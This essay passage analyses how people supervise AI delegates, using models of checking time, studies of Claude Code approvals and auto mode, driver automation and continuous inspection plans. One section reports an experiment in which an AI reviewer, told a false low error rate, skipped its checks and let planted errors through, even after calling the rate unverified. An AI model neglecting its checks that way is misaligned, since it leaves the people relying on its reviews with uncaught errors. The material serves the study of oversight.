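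### A better delegate saves time first

The escaped errors in the table stay at 0.51% while the delegate's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. This is because escaped errors are q × exp(−V / k), which equals q∗ whatever q is if V is at its best value. As long as checking is worth Ines's time, the whole benefit of a better delegate is the time she saves. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves her about 2.3 × k minutes per booking, or seven minutes for the flight. The number of wrong tickets only starts to fall once the delegate is good enough that she should stop checking.

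She can reduce escaped errors sooner if checking becomes easier. Suppose the approval request showed the flight next to her calendar entry for the trip, and this cut k from 3 minutes to 1. The break-even rate would fall to 0.17%. At an error rate of 5%, she would check for about three and a half minutes instead of seven, and a third as many errors would escape. At 0.3%, she would start checking again, for about half a minute, because that rate is above the new break-even rate.

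The line is exactly flat only under the model's assumptions that a booking has at most one error, that Ines never mistakes a correct booking for a wrong one, and that she decides in advance how long to look. If she stops as soon as she finds something, the rate of escaped errors varies a little with the AI's error rate. In Lijo's example, where the break-even rate is 0.85%, the escaped-error rate is 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%. So slightly more errors escape with a better AI, even when the checker is perfectly sensible.

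The formula for how detection grows with checking time matters more. When Lijo tried other formulas, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm, and the rate of escaped errors no longer stayed constant. The original formula also assumes that Ines would find any error if she looked for long enough. She can't find an error if the request gives no sign of it, for example when the delegate overlooks a cheaper ticket for the same flight. Since reading for longer doesn't help her catch such errors, she should leave them out of q when she decides how long to read the request.

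### Stopping altogether

Ines stopped checking her grocery orders all at once, by turning on auto-approve, rather than gradually spending less time on each one. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) offers an explanation for such sudden changes. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and verify the result, or give it to an AI without verifying. More effort makes the worker more likely to catch an error, but each additional bit of effort helps less and is more burdensome than the last.

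For any given level of verification, the worker's gain is proportional to how much they delegate. So unless the gain is exactly zero, the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Small differences in how well people verify, or in how good the AI is, can then move workers abruptly between the three ways of working. Huang and colleagues get this result by assuming unbiased workers who know the odds and choose what is best for themselves.

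In the flight formula, the best checking time shrinks smoothly to zero as the error rate falls. If each check also takes a fixed amount of time to start, the drop to zero is abrupt. Suppose Ines needs one minute to stop what she's doing, open the app and find the request. At error rates just above 1%, she would spend that minute and then check for a little over two minutes. Just below 1%, the check would save her less than the minute it takes to start, so she would not open the app. An observer might think she had suddenly become careless, when the delegate had only become slightly more accurate.

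### When the user gets the error rate wrong

All of this assumes that Ines knows q, and she doesn't. Suppose that she believes the error rate is m times lower than it really is. She will check for k × ln(m) minutes too few. As long as she still checks at all, m times as many errors will escape as should. If the true rate for flights is 5% and she believes it's 1%, she checks for two minutes instead of seven, and the share of bookings with an escaped error rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Lijo gives the average loss as

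loss = k × (m − 1 − ln m)

which is about seven minutes per booking in this case. Ines saves about five minutes of checking and fixing, and she can see that she has saved them. The extra wrong tickets cost her about twelve, but she pays for those much later and all at once, and may put them down to bad luck.

A user loses much less time by being too suspicious of a delegate than by trusting it too much. She loses about 20 minutes per booking if she believes its error rate is 1% when it's really 10%, but only about four if she believes it's 10% when it's really 1%. A user who is unsure of the rate should therefore check somewhat more than her best guess suggests.

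Ines's own records would lead her to make the more expensive mistake of checking too little. They show an error rate of only 0.5% because they leave out the errors she missed. If she applied that figure to flights, she would stop checking them, since it is just below the break-even rate of 0.51%. If the true rate for flights was 2%, she should have spent four minutes checking each one.

It's hard to tell from people's behavior whether they have made this mistake. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. If they over-trusted the AI, we would expect them to be faster and more often wrong, as they were.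 But they may have known the risk and not cared much, since a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences. As Lijo says, the published data fit both explanations. An experiment could distinguish them by varying the consequences of a mistake, or by telling people how often the AI was wrong.

### What a good record is evidence of

Even an accurate record can give the wrong q for a particular action. Suppose that 980 of the delegate's 1,000 actions for Ines were routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 20 were unusual, with an error rate of 50%. The delegate would make about 20 errors in total, an overall error rate of about 2%. If Ines sets q at 2% for every action, she checks routine actions like buying groceries too much and unusual ones far too little.

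People make this kind of inference with much more at stake. Aerossurance describes a near miss on the railway at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site while trains were running, and nothing had happened. After lunch they assumed they could do the same. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. One safe walk was very weak evidence about the next, since they had learned little more than that no train had come that time.

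A record can also go out of date when the user's tastes or the delegate change. If Ines gives up meat in June, a delegate that has ordered her shopping correctly for a year will start making preference errors, because its 50 good orders are evidence about the tastes she used to have. If the company behind the delegate replaces the underlying model, the old record belongs partly to a different system. It is sensible to check again for a while after either change, but Ines may not notice that her tastes have shifted, and the company may not tell her about the new model.

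### How many clean checks it takes

If Ines wants to establish that the error rate for flights is below 0.51%, she can check a run of bookings thoroughly and see whether they are all correct. If the true rate were q, the chance that n bookings in a row would be correct is (1 − q) to the power n. She can rule out a rate as high as q∗, with 95% confidence, once that chance is below 5%. This takes about

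n = 3 / q∗

clean checks. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Lijo takes it from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who wrote about it for doctors. For the flight it comes to about 590 bookings. If Ines flies six times a year, she will need nearly a century. For a weekly order with a break-even rate of 5%, she would need 59 clean checks, or a little over a year.

The checks also have to catch every error. If Ines spends only two minutes on each booking, she will miss half of the errors and need about 1,200 clean checks to establish the same thing. A year of glancing at requests and seeing nothing wrong is much weaker evidence than it feels.

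A defender of Ines's choice can fairly answer that 95% confidence is a standard for scientists, and she only has to decide whether to spend a few minutes checking. Every term in the cost formula that depends on the error rate q is proportional to it, so her average estimate of q is all she needs. Suppose she starts by thinking every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which is pessimistic about a delegate that has passed any tests. After n clean checks, her average estimate is 1 / (n + 2), which drops below 0.51% after 195 checks. If she started with a better opinion of the delegate, she could stop sooner.

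That is still more than 30 years of flights. For rare and expensive actions, users can't learn from experience alone that checking has stopped being worthwhile. They would have to rely on other people's records, for example if the delegate's company published how often its flight bookings went wrong. Such figures would help users judge the risk of wrong dates and airports, but would be less useful for judging whether the delegate knows that Ines would rather pay more than change planes at night.

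Early checks are also worth more than the cost formula implies. The formula counts only the error a check might find in this booking, but Ines also learns something from the check about the next one. A new user should therefore check for longer than the best V, and check some things that look safe. Ines did roughly this at first, though she later extended auto-approve to replies and meetings, where she had to judge the delegate on different evidence.

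### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer. One Claude model wrote one-page briefs containing nine figures about three companies, and another checked them against the companies' filings. Lijo put a single wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up only one line of a filing at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. According to its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

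When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but hardly ever checked only some of the lines. At 2%, it looked up nothing in about three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of reviews, and at 10% and above it always did. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. So the reviewer switched from checking nothing to checking everything near the right error rate, but did not increase its checking gradually as the formula does.

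Lijo then gave the reviewer briefs of which 30% were wrong, but told it that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when it knew the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to the errors it let through. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the whole loss came from not looking. A warning to treat the claimed record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the claimed rate unverified and then checked nothing.

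The experiment also included a case where checking wasn't worth it. The model that wrote the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them. If the briefs are treated as independent checks, its error rate was below about 2%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check would be worthwhile. That assumption is generous because many briefs covered the same companies.

As Lijo says, none of this is evidence about people. The reviewer's instructions said how serious a mistake would be, which people are almost never told. It didn't get tired, and it had no other task. The test used one reviewer model, one kind of document and mostly planted errors. It does show that a checker can check too little because it has a false belief about the error rate, even when it is neither distracted nor bad at spotting errors.

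### People who are paid to check

Companies also employ people to check the work of AI systems. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study how to pay them. They build on Bastani and Cachon (2025), who described a "human-AI contracting paradox." The company can't see how carefully someone checks, so it pays for accurate results. As the AI gets better, the results are nearly always accurate whether or not the person checks, so the company has to offer more and more money to make checking worth the effort.

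Suppose that a careful check costs the worker $2 worth of effort and catches 90% of errors, and that the company pays a bonus for every correct item. Checking raises the worker's chance of a bonus only when the AI has made an error. The bonus has to be about $22 to make checking worthwhile if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $222 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and more than $2,200 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The company would have to pay that $2,200 on almost every item to get the worker to do a $2 check, because almost every item is correct.

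Yin and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct items, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Spot-checking a random sample of the work doesn't avoid the problem. More elaborate rules based on accuracy might slow the growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

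If errors are so rare that checking costs more than it saves, the company can stop asking for it. The paradox is a problem when the rare errors are serious. If each error costs the company $10,000 and the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, a $2 check saves about $9 on average, so the company should want people to check, but it can't get them to do so by paying bonuses for accuracy.

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the planted weapons at airports. The company makes the AI give deliberately wrong answers in a small share of cases and pays workers a bonus for each one they catch. If 5% of items have a planted error, a bonus of about $44 per catch is enough in the example above. That averages about $2 an item, however accurate the AI is the rest of the time. The remedy works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones. The paper's guarantee comes from a mathematical model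 of workers who know the odds and act on them.

Ines is in a different position because she pays for the wrong ticket herself. Yin and colleagues assume that a company can withhold a bonus but can't make a worker's pay negative. A wrong ticket is in effect a fine on Ines equal to the harm it does her. She therefore doesn't need to be paid to check, and if she checks less as errors become rarer, it's because she has less to gain from checking.

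The break-even formula shows the same difference. If the company loses 600 minutes to a missed error but the employee responsible for checking loses only 60, the employee's break-even rate is 6% instead of 0.51%. At an error rate of 5%, the employee will not check, and ten times as many errors will escape as the company would like. Huang and colleagues describe this kind of conflict, in which workers who choose sensibly for themselves can leave their institution worse off. In their model, access to AI can't make the outcome worse when the worker and the institution want the same things, because the worker could always go on doing the job by hand.

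That reassurance holds only where Ines herself bears the loss. If the delegate files the school's message with the newsletters, her son misses the trip. If it gives the neighbour a wrong answer about the spare key, the neighbour is left standing outside. Ines may care a lot about both, but when she decides how much mail to read, she may consider only the trouble that mistakes cause her.

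## The view that experienced users supervise differently, not less

A person who stops approving every action may have started to watch for trouble instead, as a manager does once a new employee has settled in. Ines approves fewer actions than she did in January, which counts as less supervision under both views so far, but she may have changed how she supervises in the same way.

The main evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This part of the study covers Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes and runs code. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

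More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

According to Anthropic, beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring", and argues that requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anything safer. On this account, we can learn little about how well Ines supervises from her auto-approve setting. We would also need to know how often she steps in, and whether she does so at the right moments.

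### What the interruptions can show

People can't interrupt an agent if they have walked away from it, so at least some experienced users were following some of the work. Following the work is easier with Claude Code than with a delegate like Ines's, which reorders the groceries while she is at work. Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the programmer is often sitting in front of it.

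An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Even counting only the real corrections wouldn't show what share of errors users catch, because nobody knows how many they let pass.

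The overall rise in interruptions could come entirely from greater use of auto-approve. Suppose that people never interrupt sessions in which they approve each action, since they can refuse the next request instead, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Beginners interrupt 5% of turns overall and use auto-approve in 20% of sessions, so they would interrupt 25% of auto-approved turns. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and use auto-approve in 40% of sessions, so they would interrupt 22.5% of auto-approved turns, slightly less than beginners. The first assumption is extreme, but Anthropic's post combines both kinds of session in its interruption rates, so the rise doesn't show that anyone watches auto-approved work more closely.

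The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. These users may have interrupted often from the start, and people who disliked the agent may have left. Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their tenth session to their 750th to separate learning from selection.

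Anthropic names two other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, average interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That looks more like people sensibly stepping in less as the agent improves. The difference in the main result is also small, at four turns in a hundred, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

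The study is hard to apply to Ines mainly because she gets less feedback than programmers do. Programmers can run the code, see a test fail and learn which jobs the agent handles badly. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. When Ines's delegate buys the more expensive of two identical toothpastes, no error appears, so she has no occasion to learn to watch for it. She also has less chance to undo mistakes, because her delegate sends emails every day. In Anthropic's wider data on agents, only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, and its example of one is sending an email to a customer.

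### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives 93% in its account of Anthropic's earlier work. Anthropic thinks many people are clicking through by reflex, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

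Neither percentage can establish this. If 2% of the delegate's requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all requests and a person who never reads them approves 100%. An approval rate of 97% could therefore come from excellent review or from almost none, depending on how many requests deserved a refusal.

The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. So people who approve single commands with little checking do object to larger decisions, which fits the idea that experienced users save their attention for what matters. Some of the gap may exist because plans are wrong more often, or because users think of something better once they see a plan. Ines might similarly approve a $62 grocery order at a glance but object to every day of a proposed holiday itinerary.

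Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

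The setting may explain part of this, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that a person approving commands will recognise a dangerous one when it eventually appears. The dangerous command was also much easier to recognise than a preference error.

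The same commands went to auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions and lets the rest run without asking. It blocked 89%. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic was using these results to justify making auto mode the default in August 2026, which gave it a reason to publish figures that make human approval look poor. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on several paid plans.

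Approval prompts may be a weak safeguard, but what replaces them is not necessarily strong. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed altogether. Auto mode targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would probably not stop an order for a bag of dark-roast coffee.

### Choosing when to check

If supervising well means stepping in at the right moments, users need to know when those are. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this for agents that carry out long tasks in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for jobs such as planning a trip or filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked confirming the result only at the end. Six said being able to take control at any time didn't help, because they still didn't know when to look.

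That is some evidence against Anthropic's account, although these people were new to the agents and the account is about experienced users. They also failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it was hard to say whether that was wrong. In the other three, all in a cooking game, people could see that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake.

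When the final result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start, read through the steps until they found the error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues built their model on this pattern. The main trade-off is easy to see in a simplified version. Suppose a task has n steps between one confirmation and the next, and the agent gets each right with probability p. Step 3 will need redoing if any of the first three steps goes wrong, which has a chance of 1 − p³. Adding up the chances for all n steps gives

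average number of redone steps = (1 − p) + (1 − p²) + … + (1 − pⁿ)

For a ten-step trip with p at 90%, the agent will redo 4.1 steps on average if Ines confirms only at the end. If she also confirms after step 5, the average falls to 2.6. If she confirms every step, it falls to 1.0, but she has to confirm ten times. At 20 seconds a step, the confirmation after step 5 saves about 30 seconds of redoing, so it saves time overall if it takes less than 30 seconds. The full model also includes the time spent searching for the error, allows for redone steps failing again, and uses a separate reliability for each step. It then works backwards from the last step to find the schedule that takes the least time.

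Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played the cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average when the model placed the confirmations and 265 when people confirmed only at the end, a reduction of 13.5% overall and 17.4% for shopping. The scheduled confirmations shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and by almost nothing when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra confirmations made the task 4.5% longer. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled confirmations.

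This shows that well-timed checks can save time, but not that they catch more errors over months of use. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully, whereas Ines would find an error in only one of every 50 actions. The model also assumes that right and wrong results are easy to tell apart, but some preference errors in the hotel bookings were hard to recognize.

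Participants weren't very good at judging when to check either. One wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final check for adding groceries to a cart. Agents often failed at the shopping task, though many people considered it trivial. The model scheduled more confirmations there because it used the agent's measured error rate. Ines made the same kind of judgement in April, when she chose groceries as the first thing to stop approving. She may well have been right, but a task that seems simple to a person can still be hard for an agent.

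### Drivers over their first month

Zhou and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show how supervision changes over weeks. Some of the best evidence on that comes from cars with partial automation, which steer within the lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. The driver still has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, has studied such drivers with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks while equipment in the car recorded what they did. The longer they used the car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, the more likely they became to handle a phone or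 take both hands off the wheel.

By the end of the month, the ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally put these figures at about two and 12, but a correction notice raised them. With adaptive cruise control alone, which manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver, drivers were no more disengaged than when they drove by hand. The sample is small, but the study compared each driver with their own earlier behavior, so the change can't be explained by some people dropping out, which might explain the Claude Code result.

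IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on three groups of Volvo drivers, 29 people in all, who used different versions of the Pilot Assist software. Two groups were more distracted while using it in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group didn't become more distracted, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

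A second experiment in the same report helps interpret the interruptions. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. Whenever the car sensed no hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder, which the driver could dismiss by nudging the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated into stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to keep the reminders from escalating, but recordings showed that around the reminders they looked away from the road, did other things and took their hands off the wheel more than before. If IIHS had counted only responses, the drivers would have seemed to be supervising better.

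Nudging the wheel is more like clicking "approve" than interrupting an agent, because the car prompts the driver to do it. The Tesla drivers therefore don't refute Anthropic's view, but they do show that a person can interact with an automated system more often while giving it less attention. A count of interactions should therefore be paired with some measure of attention or caught errors.

The effort of stepping in also seems to matter. Some cars switch their automation off when the driver steers, and others allow small adjustments without switching off. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars allow adjustments were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These figures reflect what drivers said they would do, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A comparable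 delegate would let Ines change one item in an order without cancelling the order or turning off auto-approve.

Like Ines, drivers use an automated system in ordinary life for weeks and seldom see it fail. But Ines can ignore a grocery order for a day at little risk, while a driver has to watch continuously and may die after a few seconds' lapse, so it is hard to defend a driver's looking away as an efficient use of attention. The car studies are good evidence that attention drifts with familiarity, but they didn't measure how many of the automation's failures the drivers missed.

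### Households that stopped seeing their bills

Automatic bill payment is closer to what Ines has set up. The household gives permission once, money leaves the account every month, and nobody has to look at the amount. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested whether people use more electricity after enrolling. He used records from 1994 to 2010 from Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, including more than 14 million monthly residential bills. He compared the change in electricity use among customers who enrolled with the change among those who hadn't.

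Enrolment raised electricity use by 4.0% in homes and by as much as 8.1% in businesses. Low-income customers who joined a programme that spread their costs evenly over the year used 6.7% more. Sexton attributes these increases to people underestimating the price of electricity when they don't see the bill. *Dynamic Salience with Intermittent Billing*, which uses hourly readings from household meters, supports the idea that people respond to seeing what they spend.

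The result is somewhat weaker because customers chose whether to enrol. Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015) says that Sexton sampled the two groups at random, but enrolment itself was not randomly assigned. A family that signed up for automatic payment when a baby arrived would probably have used more electricity anyway. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of fixed differences between households, but not the effect of changes that coincide with enrolment.

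The households' spending could drift upwards even if every payment was correct, and Sexton didn't study whether they missed billing errors. Similarly, Ines's weekly order might grow from $62 to $65 because she no longer notices the total. There is no mistake for her to interrupt, and she might not reject any single order if she saw it. On a $150 electricity bill, 4% is $6 a month, which many people would pay to avoid the chore, so the result doesn't prove that the households look too little. But it gives no sign that people who stop seeing routine bills watch their spending in some other way instead.

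Sexton suggests requiring customers to open an email, click a link to a website or read a text message at least once a month before the payment goes through. A delegate could do the same with a monthly total. Reading it would take Ines a few seconds and show her a slow rise that she couldn't see in any single order. Given the tester study, though, she probably wouldn't still be reading the number after 50 months of clicking.

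### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Anthropic's account supposes that experience makes people better supervisors. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face, and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society, argue nearly the opposite in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long use of agents wears down the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task that a good overseer needs, so people become less fit to intervene as they hand over more.

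This is a stronger claim than saying that Ines checks too rarely. If she has only shifted her attention, she can check again when the delegate books something expensive, but that won't be enough if she has lost the knowledge she needs to judge the booking.

The paper is a position paper with no new data, and much of its support is indirect. It starts from Bainbridge's argument about control rooms. It also cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity, measured with scalp electrodes, in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and the essay writers were getting help with a task, not supervising an agent. The paper also relies on programmers' own accounts of boredom and losing touch with their code.

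Its most relevant evidence is a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers overseeing coding agents. The developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts could let errors through, but they could also be a skilled way to supervise with limited time. To show that overseeing agents makes people worse at catching errors, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of it, ideally alongside a group that kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test. Anthropic's testers did get worse within a session, but that could be fatigue, which can pass overnight, rather than a lasting loss of skill.

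Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user has to keep in mind. This is a fair account of why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Their remedies include regular practice at the task without AI, breaks, and rotating people between jobs. An employer can arrange these, but Ines would have to arrange them herself, perhaps by doing one weekly shop a month by hand. She would relearn what things cost, but lose a quarter of the time the delegate saves her on groceries.

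She is less likely to forget her own tastes than prices, since she doesn't need practice to know that she hates dark-roast coffee. People who have delegated a task from the start may never acquire the background knowledge that she is losing. A programmer who has written code for ten years can use that experience to supervise Claude Code, but a teenager whose delegate has always handled their banking won't have comparable experience.

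Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the agent worse, though they have not observed it. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions. A personal delegate could develop a simpler version of this loop without retraining. If Ines doesn't bother to return the dark roast, the delegate's records will show a fifth purchase and no complaint, which is further evidence for ordering it again.

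## Whether a more reliable delegate lets more errors through

Under all three views, Ines could catch a smaller share of her delegate's errors as it gets better. This is the weak form of the reliability paradox, and it has decent support. The strong form, in which more errors get past her in total, is harder to bring about, and it is arithmetically impossible if the improvement is large enough.

### How much worse it can get

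Let e be the error rate and d the catch rate. Then

escaped errors = e × (1 − d)

The catch rate can't fall below zero, so escaped errors can't exceed e. If the error rate falls from e₀ to e₁, more errors can escape than before only if

e₁ > e₀ × (1 − d₀)

In other words, the new delegate has to make more errors than used to escape from the old one.

Suppose the old delegate is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of actions are uncaught errors. If the new delegate is wrong 5% of the time and the user catches only 40% of the errors, that share rises to 3%, and the more reliable delegate lets more errors through. If the new delegate is wrong 2% of the time, the share can't exceed 2%, even if the user never checks.

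Between those cases, the user has to stay fairly alert to avoid letting more errors through than before. She has to catch at least 60% of the errors if the delegate's error rate is 5%, half if it is 4%, and a third if it is 3%, so a modest improvement in reliability is riskier than a big one. The change is also riskier for careful users than for careless ones. A user who caught only 20% of the old delegate's errors was left with an error rate of 8%, so any delegate with a lower rate than that will leave her better off, even if she checks nothing.

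The earlier version of Ines's delegate made 40 errors a year, and 10 of them got past her. If its replacement made fewer than 10, she could stop checking and still let fewer errors through. The current version makes 20, so if she stopped checking, twice as many would get through as before.

Two delegates with nearly the same error rate can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

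### A habit that produces the strong form

In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan to reduce the work of inspecting goods on a production line. The inspector checks every item until i items in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction f of them. After finding a bad item, the inspector goes back to checking every one. A person could easily fall into the same habit with a delegate, checking everything at first, less after a run of good results, and more again after an error.

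Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the mathematics. Over a long period,

share of actions checked = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − e)^i)

Suppose Ines cuts back to checking one action in ten after 50 clean ones, and she catches every error in the actions she checks. Her catch rate then equals the share of actions she checks.

| Error rate | Share checked | Escaped errors | Average run of full checking | Average run of spot checks |
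|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 1,930 actions | 100 actions |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 167 actions | 250 actions |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 87 actions | 500 actions |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 65 actions | 1,000 actions |
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% | 57 actions | 2,000 actions |

Escaped errors rise as the delegate's error rate falls from 10% to about 4%, then decline as it improves further. The last two columns show why. Once Ines has relaxed, she checks one action in ten, so on average nine errors escape before she catches one. This happens once per cycle of full checking and spot checks, however good the delegate is, so the rate of escaped errors depends only on how long a cycle lasts.

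Cycles are long with a bad delegate because Ines almost never sees 50 clean actions in a row and so hardly ever relaxes, and long with a very good one because errors are rare. With a middling delegate, she relaxes easily and there are still plenty of errors to miss. At an error rate of 4%, nine errors escape in every 417 actions, compared with nine in about 2,030 at 10%.

The delegate's error rate has to fall twentyfold, from 10% to 0.5%, before as few errors escape as at the start. Ines's actual year, with a 2% error rate and 15 escaped errors in 1,000 actions, looks much like the middle row.

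The results depend on Ines's checking habits. If she relaxed after only 20 clean actions, escaped errors would peak at 5.2% of actions, at an error rate of about 10%, and any further drop in the error rate would help her. If she went back to full checking only after finding a second error among the next 50 actions she checked, 2.7% of actions would be escaped errors at an error rate of 4%, instead of 2.2%.

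The assumption that she catches every error she looks at matters even more. If she catches only half, escaped errors make up 7.0% of actions at an error rate of 10%, 3.5% at 4% and 0.9% at 1%, so the rise disappears. She was catching so few of the bad delegate's errors that she loses little protection by checking less. The strong form holds only if the user starts out as a good checker, so it is less likely for errors that are hard to see.

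The formula also assumes that errors occur independently and at a constant rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without this assumption the plan still limits how many errors escape, but at a different level. For Ines the limit would be 15% of actions. Errors would reach it only if the delegate was always right while she checked everything and always wrong once she switched to spot checks. It would complete 50 correct actions and then an average of ten wrong ones, the last of which she would catch, so nine in 60 would escape. Hryniewicz notes that a later statistician attributed this worst case to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector.

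A milder version of this problem can occur without a demon. Ines might relax her checks after 50 easy grocery orders and then give the delegate harder jobs, or the company might replace the model just after she stops checking. Hryniewicz considers a sudden jump from a low error rate to a high one much more realistic than the demon.

### Why the ideal checker does better

If a user checks optimally, her escaped errors stay level as her delegate improves, and then fall. Unlike a user with Dodge's habit, she knows the current error rate and can check each action for exactly as long as is worthwhile. In the flight-booking example, if the error rate were 4%, she would check every booking until the chance of a remaining error fell to the break-even rate of 0.51%. Under Dodge's rule, she would leave more than half of the bookings unopened, each with a 4% chance of being wrong.

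A false belief about the error rate isn't enough to produce the strong form. In Lijo's model, a user who always thinks the delegate is ten times better than it is lets far too many errors through, but the number never rises as the delegate improves. It rises only if her over-trust grows. If she knows her delegate gets 10% of bookings wrong and checks accordingly, 0.51% escape. If the delegate then improves to 5%, but she is so impressed that she thinks the rate is 1%, 2.5% escape.

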